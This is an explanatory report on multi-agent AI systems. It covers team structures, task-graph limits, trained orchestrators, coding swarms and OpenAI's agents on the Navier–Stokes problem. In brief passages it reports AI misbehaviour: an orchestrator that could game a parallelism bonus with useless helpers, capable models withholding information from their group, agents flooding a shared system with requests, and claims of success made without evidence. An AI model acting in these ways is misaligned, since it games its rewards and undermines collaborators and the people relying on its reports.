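- In a decentralized team, all the agents exchange messages over several rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its helpers can also exchange some messages directly.

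The latest version of the study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and one of the five structures. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams had at most four agents, except in a separate trial with up to nine.

Kim and colleagues report that they matched compute at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so a team's members had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. The match seems to have been incomplete. Single agents and centralized teams succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the centralized teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Because extra tokens could have helped the teams, the results where teams did worse than single agents are more convincing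 than those where they did better.

### Results by type of task

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralized | about 55%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralized | about 21%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralized | about 56%, independent |
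| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, centralized |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |

Relative to single agents, team performance ranged from 70% worse, for independent teams on PlanCraft, to 80.8% better, for centralized teams on financial analysis. Teams did 0.3% worse on average across all the benchmarks, but this figure is not much use for choosing a structure for a particular job. The small differences on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench could easily be due to chance, since each configuration attempted only 20 tasks from each benchmark.

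The logs from the two extreme cases show why they differ. In a financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these in sequence and covered each less thoroughly. To make a stone wall in PlanCraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone onto a grid and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, but only the crafting agent had anything useful to do, because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

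### Task graphs and serial depth

A task graph makes this difference precise. Each step of the job is a point, and an arrow runs from one step to another if the second needs the result of the first. A step is ready once all the steps it depends on are finished.

Suppose the job is a report on a company. Planning it takes 1 hour. Research then takes 3 hours for revenue, 4 for costs and 2 for legal risks, and these three steps don't depend on one another. Writing the report takes 2 hours and can't start until all the research is done, and checking it takes another hour. The work totals 13 hours, but the longest chain runs through planning, costs, writing and checking, so the serial depth is 1 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 8 hours.

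| Agents | Hours to finish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 8 |

With N agents, the job takes at least as long as the serial depth and at least as long as the total work divided by N. Adding agents can lower only the second limit. Amdahl's law gives a similar limit on speedup using only the serial share of the work, but a dependency graph also shows which steps an orchestrator could usefully split. If two agents can each research half of the costs in 2 hours, the longest chain then runs through revenue and four agents finish in 7 hours, while splitting the legal research would save no time.

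*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates swarms on much larger graphs. When an agent runs out of ready steps, a coordinator starts a new agent on a step that is ready elsewhere. Chai fitted the shape of the graphs to two real searches, in which AI systems tried recipes for training a language model and an image generator. Each step is a variation on an earlier recipe, and some steps combine several earlier ones. A typical graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and the time per step rises steadily from 1 unit in the top layer to 10 in the bottom layer.

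With these settings, all the steps together come to roughly 3,000 units of work, and a chain from top to bottom takes about 94. So a swarm couldn't finish the whole graph much more than 30 times as fast as one agent, and most agents in a swarm of a thousand would have nothing to do.

Finding the best recipe doesn't require trying them all, but it can still require a long chain of steps. In the real search for a language-model recipe, the best one was 94% of the way down. In a typical simulated graph, the chain to that depth takes about 84 units, even for an agent that makes the right choice at every step. Adding agents makes it more likely that one of them is on the right path, but doesn't shorten the path.

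### When one agent already does well

Kim and colleagues present one result as their most reliable: adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 configurations. In that formula, the benefit of a larger team is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The benefit reaches zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. The idea is plausible, because a good agent leaves a team fewer mistakes to correct, while the cost of coordination stays the same. The threshold also correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of cases (15 of 16) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

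The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be well above or below 45%. Results from the same benchmark also tend to be similar, and when Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the −0.236 estimate was no longer statistically significant. A separate term for the single agent's score stayed significant, but it shows only that systems do better on tasks where one agent does better, not that teams lose their advantage.

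With only six benchmarks, it is also hard to separate the effect of a high single-agent score from the effects of other task features. PlanCraft counts as a task where one agent already did well, but it is also the most sequential of the six. On Workbench, decentralized teams beat a single agent that scored 62.9%, and on Terminal-Bench, centralized teams lost to a single agent that scored 34.4%. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

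Even if the threshold is right, teams could still be useful as models improve. A better model raises a single agent's score on today's tasks, but people will also give it harder tasks, on which a single agent still often fails.

### Many tools and unchecked errors

Kim and colleagues also conclude that coordination hurts teams more on tasks with many tools. They attribute this to the smaller budget each agent in a team has, which leaves too little for working out how to use the tools.

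The regression does not really support this. The coefficient is −0.096 for the term that multiplies the number of tools by a system's efficiency (its success rate divided by its relative number of turns). Single agents are the most efficient systems, so a negative coefficient means that their advantage shrinks as the number of tools grows, which would favour teams. Workbench has 16 tools, far more than any other benchmark in the study, and decentralized teams did best on it. Kim and colleagues recommend a decentralized team for that kind of task.

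Independent teams in the study failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, so failures were about 1.2 times as common in the teams. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a blog post on the study's first version, reported that independent teams amplified errors by 17.2 times, and centralized teams by only 4.4 times, because the orchestrator catches mistakes before they spread. The latest version of the study explains that these two figures measure how much extra work coordination failures caused, as estimated from the tokens in the logs, and are not error rates.

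An orchestrator seems to catch some mistakes. Agents left out information established earlier at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams, compared with 8.3% in centralized ones. But more elaborate coordination also brought more misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures, which occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

The independent teams were also unusually handicapped because their outputs were never voted on, compared or tested. Their poor results are therefore not evidence against repeated sampling with a good verifier.

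### How well the regression predicts

The regression explained 37% of the variation in scores on configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373), or 41% when it used a measure of model ability based on the six benchmarks. In the first version of the study, which had 180 configurations and four benchmarks, R² was 0.513. It fell after Kim and colleagues added the two programming benchmarks, which suggests that the original formula was partly tailored to the first four.

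The model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents provide most of the predictive power. A regression with only these three variables reached 0.360. The full version's 16 additional parameters, many of which describe how the agents coordinate, improved the prediction by only 0.013.

The regression was better at choosing between structures. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a rule based on model ability alone and 20% for a random choice. But these configurations came from benchmarks also used to fit the regression. A developer who picked whichever structure usually won on each benchmark might do about as well. The regression predicted scores poorly for new kinds of tasks, so drawing the task graph is probably a better start for those.

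### Larger budgets and newer models

Kim and colleagues argue that teams face a hard ceiling at three or four agents, because conversation grows faster than the team. They fitted the total number of turns for n agents as

turns = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 157 turns for ten agents, while single agents took 7.2. With a budget of 4,800 tokens, the ten agents would have about 31 tokens per turn, compared with nearly 670 for the single agent. Thirty-one tokens is only a sentence or two, too short for much financial analysis. With a thousand times the budget, the ten agents would have about 31,000 tokens per turn. The ceiling is therefore mostly a result of the small budget, and agents now often use millions of tokens on a task. Even in the study's trial of team sizes, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

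*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) later repeated the comparison on PlanCraft with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It ran its own versions of the four team structures once each on 117 problems.

| Structure | Google's study | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8% | 60.7% |
| Independent | 17.0% | 70.1% |
| Decentralized | 33.2% | 39.3% |
| Centralized | 28.2% | 48.7% |
| Hybrid | 34.6% | 52.1% |

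Independent agents went from the worst of these five structures to the best. Their lead over a single agent was 11 problems out of 117, which could be partly luck, but the change from 17% is far too large to be luck. The newer agents probably no longer had to divide a small budget, and they worked in a shared environment, so the two versions were not identical. The teams that communicated still did worse than one agent, so a better model did not remove the harm done by discussing a task that is mostly a single chain of steps.

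Li, Li and Huang also tested their own system, in which a supervising agent specifies what each helper must deliver and checks the result before other agents can use it. The system solved 74.4% of the problems with the checks and 61.5% without them, which is about the same as one agent. Dividing a sequential task therefore does not have to hurt performance, but in this case nearly all the benefit depended on catching bad work before it reached the next step.

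Token budgets may also explain why Anthropic's 2025 research system beat a single agent by 90.2%, while the best of Google's web-research teams gained only 9.2%. Anthropic's team used far more tokens than the single agent, although the two comparisons also used different tests and models. Working in parallel also cut the time Anthropic's system took on complex queries by up to 90%. Epoch AI points out that splitting the work keeps each context shorter, because an agent on the fifth subtask doesn't need everything the first four produced in its context.

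### How well do models orchestrate?

Anthropic's engineers designed much of the organisation of its 2025 system. According to Epoch AI, they wrote long prompts that defined roles, such as a search agent and a citations agent, and set how many agents to start for a task. This works when the engineers know what kind of task to expect. For an unfamiliar task, the orchestrator has to choose the roles and the number of agents itself.

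Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its Kimi K2.5 model, released in early 2026, to decide how to split a task and how many helpers to start. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the helpers' weights fixed, so that the reward reflected the orchestrator's decisions and not changes in the helpers. Models tend to fall back on doing everything in sequence, so early in training the orchestrator also earned a bonus for running helpers in parallel. Moonshot later phased out the bonus because the orchestrator could have earned it by starting helpers that did nothing useful.

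An outside test suggests that Kimi K2.5 learned to start helpers more reliably than to benefit from them. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight types, including web searches, long reports and diagnosing software failures. The orchestrator could not use tools or solve the problem itself. It had to write instructions for helpers, choose a small model to run each one, and combine what they returned.

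| Orchestrator | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 |

All the orchestrators chose from the same pool of helpers, so the differences between them came from how they used the helpers. Kimi K2.5 kept the most helpers running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. A helper that waits for another's result, or repeats its work, raises the number of agents without making the job faster. Kimi K2.5 did relatively well at treasure hunts and at finding the causes of failures, which required giving helpers different roles. It did badly at wide web searches, which required merging many findings into one table.

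Another language model graded how well each orchestrator split the task, assigned the parts and combined the results, and the orchestrators generally scored lowest on combining. This is a problem for large swarms, because each added helper gives the orchestrator more to combine.

Gao and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4 by itself, so SwarmBench doesn't show how much a strong model gains from having a team. Claude Haiku 4.5's results give a better idea of the gain. It scored 23.8 alone and 33.1 as an orchestrator, though with more compute and help from other models. Some of the gains did not depend on parallel work. On web searches, a GPT-5.4 orchestrator scored 38.6 when it ran its helpers one after another and 38.7 when it ran them in parallel.

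Some of the orchestrators' weaknesses are easy to reduce. Gao and colleagues had a model summarise the logs of earlier runs into notes on useful workflows, practical tricks and the strengths of each helper model. With these notes, GPT-5.4's score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 at finding the causes of failures and from 48.2 to 54.7 at writing long reports. The notes about the helper models mattered most. The notes came from runs on the same benchmark, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar work.

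### Training whole teams

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained every member of a team, without assigning a leader or any roles. The team was four copies of a small model, each working on its own copy of the task. An agent could send a message to any teammate at any time and chose when to read the messages it had received. All four earned the same reward:

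R = S(1 − 0.25u)

Here S is 1 if at least one agent reached the right answer and 0 otherwise, and u is the share of its token allowance that the team used. A team that succeeded with half its allowance earned 0.875, while one that failed earned nothing and so could not gain by giving up early.

In one task, each agent received a secret number, and at least one agent had to submit the complete list in order. Teams trained with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 35% for teams that learned by imitating successful examples and 13% for teams whose members were rewarded only for their own correct answers. Sharing a number helped only an agent's teammates, so agents with individual rewards did better to wait for others to share. As training went on, more of them waited, and many stopped sharing altogether. Most teams with the shared reward settled on the efficient solution,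 in which every agent sends its number to everyone once.

Jha and colleagues trained teams of four and then tested larger ones without further training. With eight agents, the trained teams still succeeded more than twenty times as often as the imitators, but with sixteen, every method performed poorly. Complete information becomes harder to collect as a team grows. If each number reaches a particular agent with probability q, that agent receives all the others with probability q^(N − 1). When q is 98%, that probability is 94% for a team of four, 74% for sixteen and 14% for a hundred. A very large team would need to check for missing messages and request them again, or use a method that doesn't need every message.

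In the other task, agents searched a branching maze for an exit, and the team succeeded if any of them found it, so the right comparison is with repeated sampling. Jha and colleagues trained solo agents with the same number of attempts and the same token allowance per agent, then ran several at once. Four communicating agents did nearly as well as six solo agents, and six communicating agents beat six solo agents by about 7 percentage points. Four-agent teams trained without messaging had a success rate 19 points lower than those trained with it.

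The benefit came from avoiding duplicated work. Every agent saw the doors in the same order, so copies that could not communicate tended to try the same door and often failed if the exit was behind another. Communicating agents claimed different branches and reported dead ends, which nearly halved the overlap between their searches. The advantage mostly disappeared with the largest teams, because a large enough group of solo agents finds the exit anyway. Dividing up the branches might matter more on a harder search, where even a thousand solo agents would usually fail.

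These results show that agents can learn to coordinate, but they don't yet show that the method works for large models on real jobs. The models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and Jha and colleagues trained each kind of team only once. The maze teams also needed demonstrations of how to explore before reinforcement learning helped much.

Better models will not necessarily learn to cooperate without such training. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models, instructing them to maximise their group's revenue. Groups running OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while groups running the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, though both models are now old. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it, and small rewards for sharing largely overcame this. Other models were willing to help but did it badly, and explicit rules for communicating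 roughly doubled their performance.

### Epoch AI's prediction

In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that developers would stop relying on hand-written roles and would train models to start and coordinate other agents themselves. It expected major announcements within a year or two. The part about training came true within about six months, when Kimi K2.5 appeared. Jha and colleagues describe another 2026 system, Avalon-M1, which trains its agents on a collective reward. Avalon-M1 still has some built-in structure, though, since one agent acts as a chief executive and hires specialists.

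Some agent teams are still organised by hand. Li, Li and Huang got their best results on PlanCraft from explicit rules about which agent delivers what and which agent checks it. On the same problems, OpenAI's Codex scored 60.7% as a single agent and 59.0% in the version that starts its own helpers. PlanCraft is a hard test for any team, so this is weak evidence about other work, but it suggests that letting a model choose its own organisation isn't always enough.

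Epoch AI also expects that most economically valuable tasks can be divided into parts that need little shared context, but says the actual proportion is an open problem. Training can teach an orchestrator to find those parts and assign them well, but it can shorten the longest chain of steps only if the task can be divided differently.

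## Agents that share code: Anthropic's experiments

When several programmers change the same software, one person's change can break another's work. The August 2026 Anthropic report that includes the hidden-profile test also describes two experiments with large groups of coding agents. The agents hardly depended on each other in the first experiment, but had to build something together in the second.

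### Looking for bugs

Anthropic had 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The copies all had the same prompt and could talk on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating.

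| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws in core directories per million tokens | about 5 | 3.2 |

The swarm found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents but used about four times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many flaws per token. Much of that difference came from where the agents looked. Anthropic had told the independent agents to concentrate on each project's core directories. The swarm could look anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside those directories. If only the flaws inside them are counted, the swarm found about 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate.

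That comparison may be unfair to the swarm, because it includes the tokens that the swarm spent searching elsewhere. Either way, the experiment can't show how much communication helped, since the swarm also had more freedom to choose where to search. A comparison with independent agents that had the same freedom would have separated the two effects.

The independent agents found 21 flaws. The swarm had also found 12 of these, so the independent agents added just 9 to its 266. Anthropic concludes from the small overlap that the two methods largely complement each other, but the overlap could not have exceeded 21. It is more useful for estimating how many flaws remained. The swarm found 57% of the independent agents' flaws. If it also found 57% of all the flaws in the core directories, where it found about 133, those directories contained about 230. The true total is probably higher, because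 both methods are likely to find the easiest flaws first.

The swarm was still finding flaws at a roughly constant rate late in the run, so a longer search would probably have found more. Its agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this sort of coordination to overtake independent search in future.

### Building a game

An agent that misses a flaw doesn't affect the other agents' searches, but agents building software together rely on each other's code, which makes the work harder. Anthropic tested this by having groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. It tried five models and three prompts. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams (such as programming, art and play-testing), and the third made one agent the chief executive and told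 the others to take assignments from it.

Agents added code to the game by opening pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before someone merges them into the main version. Anthropic measured the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged by the end of the run. The merge rate fell as groups grew, most steeply for the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The choice of prompt made little difference. In groups of 80, agents running these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

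Larger groups have more trouble because each pull request can conflict with more others. Suppose each agent has one open pull request, and any two have a 2% chance of conflicting. A pull request then has an 83% chance of having no conflicts in a group of 10, but only a 20% chance in a group of 80. Agents that cannot resolve conflicts will therefore get much less of their work merged in a large group.

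Agents can also avoid conflicts by keeping to their own files, so Anthropic measured code sharing too. If an agent wrote a fraction w of a file, other agents wrote 1 − w of it. The agent's code sharing is the average of 1 − w over its files, with each file weighted by w:

code sharing = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another has a code sharing of 18%. Without the weights, it would be 50%. The weights keep a small edit to someone else's file from counting as much as joint work on a file.

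Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, mainly because each agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, and no model's agents shared much. Working in separate files is often sensible, but it can leave no agent responsible for the connections between them. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes a team that rebuilt the interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a helper. Two libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent provided it. That omission accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that a single agent passed and the team failed.

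All the games were bad. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, their interfaces were baffling and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic says that models have poor taste in games and still need a lot of human direction. Even a bad game could have a high merge rate, because the rate shows only that the agents' changes fitted together. Anthropic gives no scores for the games, so the experiment doesn't show whether 80 agents made a better game than 10.

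### Two agents against one

The game experiment also had no single agent for comparison. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on smaller jobs, where two agents each add a feature to the same software. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that wrote both features. Messages between the agents reduced conflicts between their edits but didn't significantly improve the success rate. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write features that didn't work together.

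A newer model had the same difficulty. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues gave two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 one request each and told neither copy about the other.

| Type of task | One agent with both requests | Two agents working at once |
|---|---|---|
| The two changes must work together | 86% | 57% |
| The two changes compete for the same code | 62% | 16% |

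Telling the agents about each other hardly helped, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually discussed the right things, but some read messages too late or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Mediratta and colleagues had kept only tasks that need close coordination, so these were harder than most shared work. An orchestrator that could see both requests might have given both to one agent.

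### Copies that make the same choices

Copies of a model also tend to have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at once, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of development) called "mvp-game-loop". They had presumably all decided to begin with the same basic version of the game. When Anthropic asked each agent in another swarm to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images by simulating light, or a compiler that could compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could have warned each other. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents gave their first story the same title.

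This is related to the correlated errors that limit voting, but it affects what agents work on as well as whether they are right. If 18 agents start on the same piece of work, the effort of 17 may be wasted. Agents can also interfere with each other. In another Anthropic experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity flooded it with automated requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

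Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on how to work, but a forum may not be enough, because the agents building impressive things could already communicate. Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% of the failures to agents that had been told their partner's plans but acted as if that work wasn't happening.

Locks are a stricter way to keep agents from duplicating work. In a compiler project at Anthropic, an agent claimed a task by creating a file named after it, and if another agent had already claimed that task, the system made the second agent choose a different one. This works only if both agents give the task the same name, so the copies' habit of choosing identical names might help. An orchestrator can also assign different tasks from the start, or the developer can start agents at different times so that later ones can see what earlier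 ones are doing. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different contexts and often run different models.

### A compiler and a browser

Two projects from early 2026 show what large groups of agents could build with the models of that time. In one, which Carlini ran at Anthropic, agents wrote a compiler, which translates programs written in the language C into instructions that a processor can run (Carlini, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). In the other, which the engineer Wilson Lin ran at Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, agents wrote a web browser (Lin, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*).

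| | C compiler | Web browser |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
| Agents at once | 16 | hundreds, with a peak of about 2,000 |
| Duration | two weeks | about a week |
| Cost | just under $20,000 (2.1 billion tokens) | trillions of tokens |
| Code written | 100,000 lines | over 1 million lines |

The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites. But it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for part of the start-up code on one type of processor. The programs it produced were also less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. According to Willison in *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, compared it to a competent textbook implementation by a strong undergraduate team.

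The browser was much less finished. In a demonstration for *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), it loaded GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN a little slowly but usably. JavaScript, which most modern websites need, did not work, because an agent had switched it off while others were still writing that part. The agents had also used existing libraries for some components, although the aim was to write a browser from scratch. Cursor's chief executive said that it "kind of works", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build...*

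A developer who writes as embedding-shapes was harsher, reporting in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that none of the latest 100 commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly. This was partly because of how Cursor ran the project. Lin later explained in *Towards self-driving codebases* that requiring every commit to be free of errors brought the whole system to a halt, because many agents would try to fix the same small mistake and get in each other's way. Cursor therefore allowed a steady rate of errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. A system like this needs a final round of repairs before anyone can use the software.

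At some points in both projects, adding more agents stopped helping. At first, the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them working in parallel again by compiling most of Linux's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault involved the files the new compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs.

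Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke code that had worked before. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the compiler's remaining faults but did not fully succeed, and he thought the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large project. A better model therefore made it possible to compile large projects, which more copies might not have done.

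Cursor's agents had trouble coordinating at first. They had to lock a shared file before claiming a task, and they held the locks too long or failed to release them. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three would have. Without the locks, the agents still avoided difficult problems and made small, safe changes. Cursor then split them into planners, which divided up the work, and workers, which each did one task on their own copy of the code. After that, most commits didn't conflict. For a time, one agent checked and merged everything, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Cursor removed it.

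Hundreds of agents then compiled the browser at the same time and overloaded the disks, so the computers became the bottleneck. In a later run, the agents divided the code into many self-contained parts, which reduced compile time and made the project several times faster.

Lin writes that the final design gave "linear scaling of token throughput", so doubling the number of agents roughly doubled the number of tokens they processed. The agents didn't necessarily build twice as much of a working browser. Lin had begun by asking whether ten times the computing power could produce ten times as much meaningful work, and that can't be judged from the amount of text and code the agents produced.

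### Returns to group size

The compiler and browser projects show that a large group of agents can finish a big job or get a long way with it. Neither includes a comparable run with fewer agents, so they don't show how much the size of the group contributed. The same is true of the bug-finding experiment, which used only one size of swarm. The game experiment varied the number of agents, but it measured how well they coordinated, not what they achieved.

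*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how performance changes with the number of agents. It used the five hardest tasks in ProgramBench, in which agents must rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy that they can run but not read. Hidden tests then check whether the new program behaves like the original. All the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol for up to six hours, chose what to work on and merged their work without an orchestrator.

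| Agents | Average share of hidden tests passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% |
| 8 | 20.7% |
| 32 | 26.5% |
| 128 | 28.8% |

With 128 times as many agents, the programs passed about one and a half times as many tests. On one of the five tasks, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Each doubling added an average of about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that. The increase from 128 to 1,024 agents may be partly luck, since Lyu and colleagues found that two runs of the same system on a ProgramBench task typically differ by about 7 points.

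Larger groups of agents also made faster progress. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check. A group of 32 took an hour and a group of 8 took an hour and a half, while a single agent was still below 30% after two hours. Similarly, *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) reports that four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 stayed ahead of two, and two ahead of one, through the second hour of work on pandoc and another program.

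When Khatua and colleagues increased the number of agents adding features to the same software, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent added its own feature, some decline was inevitable, because every feature had to work. But if the features had succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, the success rate would have been about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, so coordination problems probably caused part of the fall. The test covered only 46 tasks and used older models.

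The gains in *Agensh* come from groups that had the same amount of time as a single agent but far more computing power. The evidence for using groups is much weaker when the cost is the same. Lyu and colleagues compared single agents with agents that could start up to 20 helpers on randomly chosen programming tasks. The helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points and made the work 2.6 to 3.8 times as expensive. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better.

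On the hard ProgramBench tasks, the helpers' advantage shrank as models improved, from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Much of the original advantage had come from extra checking, and newer models checked their work for longer without being told. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent tended to stop as soon as its own tests passed. Adding one sentence that told it to first examine the original program thoroughly raised its score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%, while adding helpers raised the cost by 275%.

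Helpers sometimes did better in very long runs. On one task, they eventually overtook a single agent at equal cost. They had split their program into 22 files, while the single agent had put all 7,728 lines of its program in one. On another task, they finished behind the single agent, partly because the main agent broke code that had been working.

The benefit of a larger team also depends on what the extra agents do. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), extra planners, which examined the original program before a lead agent wrote the code, kept raising the score as the team grew. Extra programmers stopped helping beyond four, because they split the code into more files for the lead agent to integrate. Extra checkers also stopped helping beyond four, because they found little new. A much cheaper model could do the planning,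 so a team of 17 that included cheap agents came within 1.4 points of a team of five strong agents at 70% lower cost.

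## OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Cursor's browser project had peaked at about 2,000 agents. OpenAI published no comparison with a smaller group, so it is hard to tell how much the group's size mattered.

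### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, modeled as a continuous substance instead of a collection of molecules. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a singularity, or blowup. Blowup is hard to produce because viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth out motion.

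The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one of them settles it. Versions A and B state that a fluid with no outside force on it always flows smoothly. Versions C and D state that a fluid can blow up under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's agents proved C and D. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), a paper on a related flow, gives the precise theorem.

For any viscosity, a smooth force that acts in a limited region for a limited time can make the top speed of a fluid starting at rest grow without bound while the fluid's energy stays finite. The theorem does not settle A or B.

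The singularity forms in a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) rewrote part of the proof in a more readable form. The proof first constructs a shrinking vortex that almost satisfies the equations. It then adds rapidly oscillating pulses to cancel the problematic part of the error. The remaining error is smooth, so it can serve as the outside force.

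According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents' proof relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced singularities in related equations using non-smooth forces.

### How OpenAI ran the agents

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had just begun training a new model that was unusually good at mathematics, so they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of various sizes and could message only agents in their own group.

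OpenAI gave versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups of agents and versions C and D to others. This was a sensible precaution, because copies of a model tend to take the same approach. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity. If the model had picked up that belief from older papers, most agents free to choose a version might have tried to prove that flows stay smooth.

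One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can blow up even with no outside force. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was its most promising target. It moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof to start from. It also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available.

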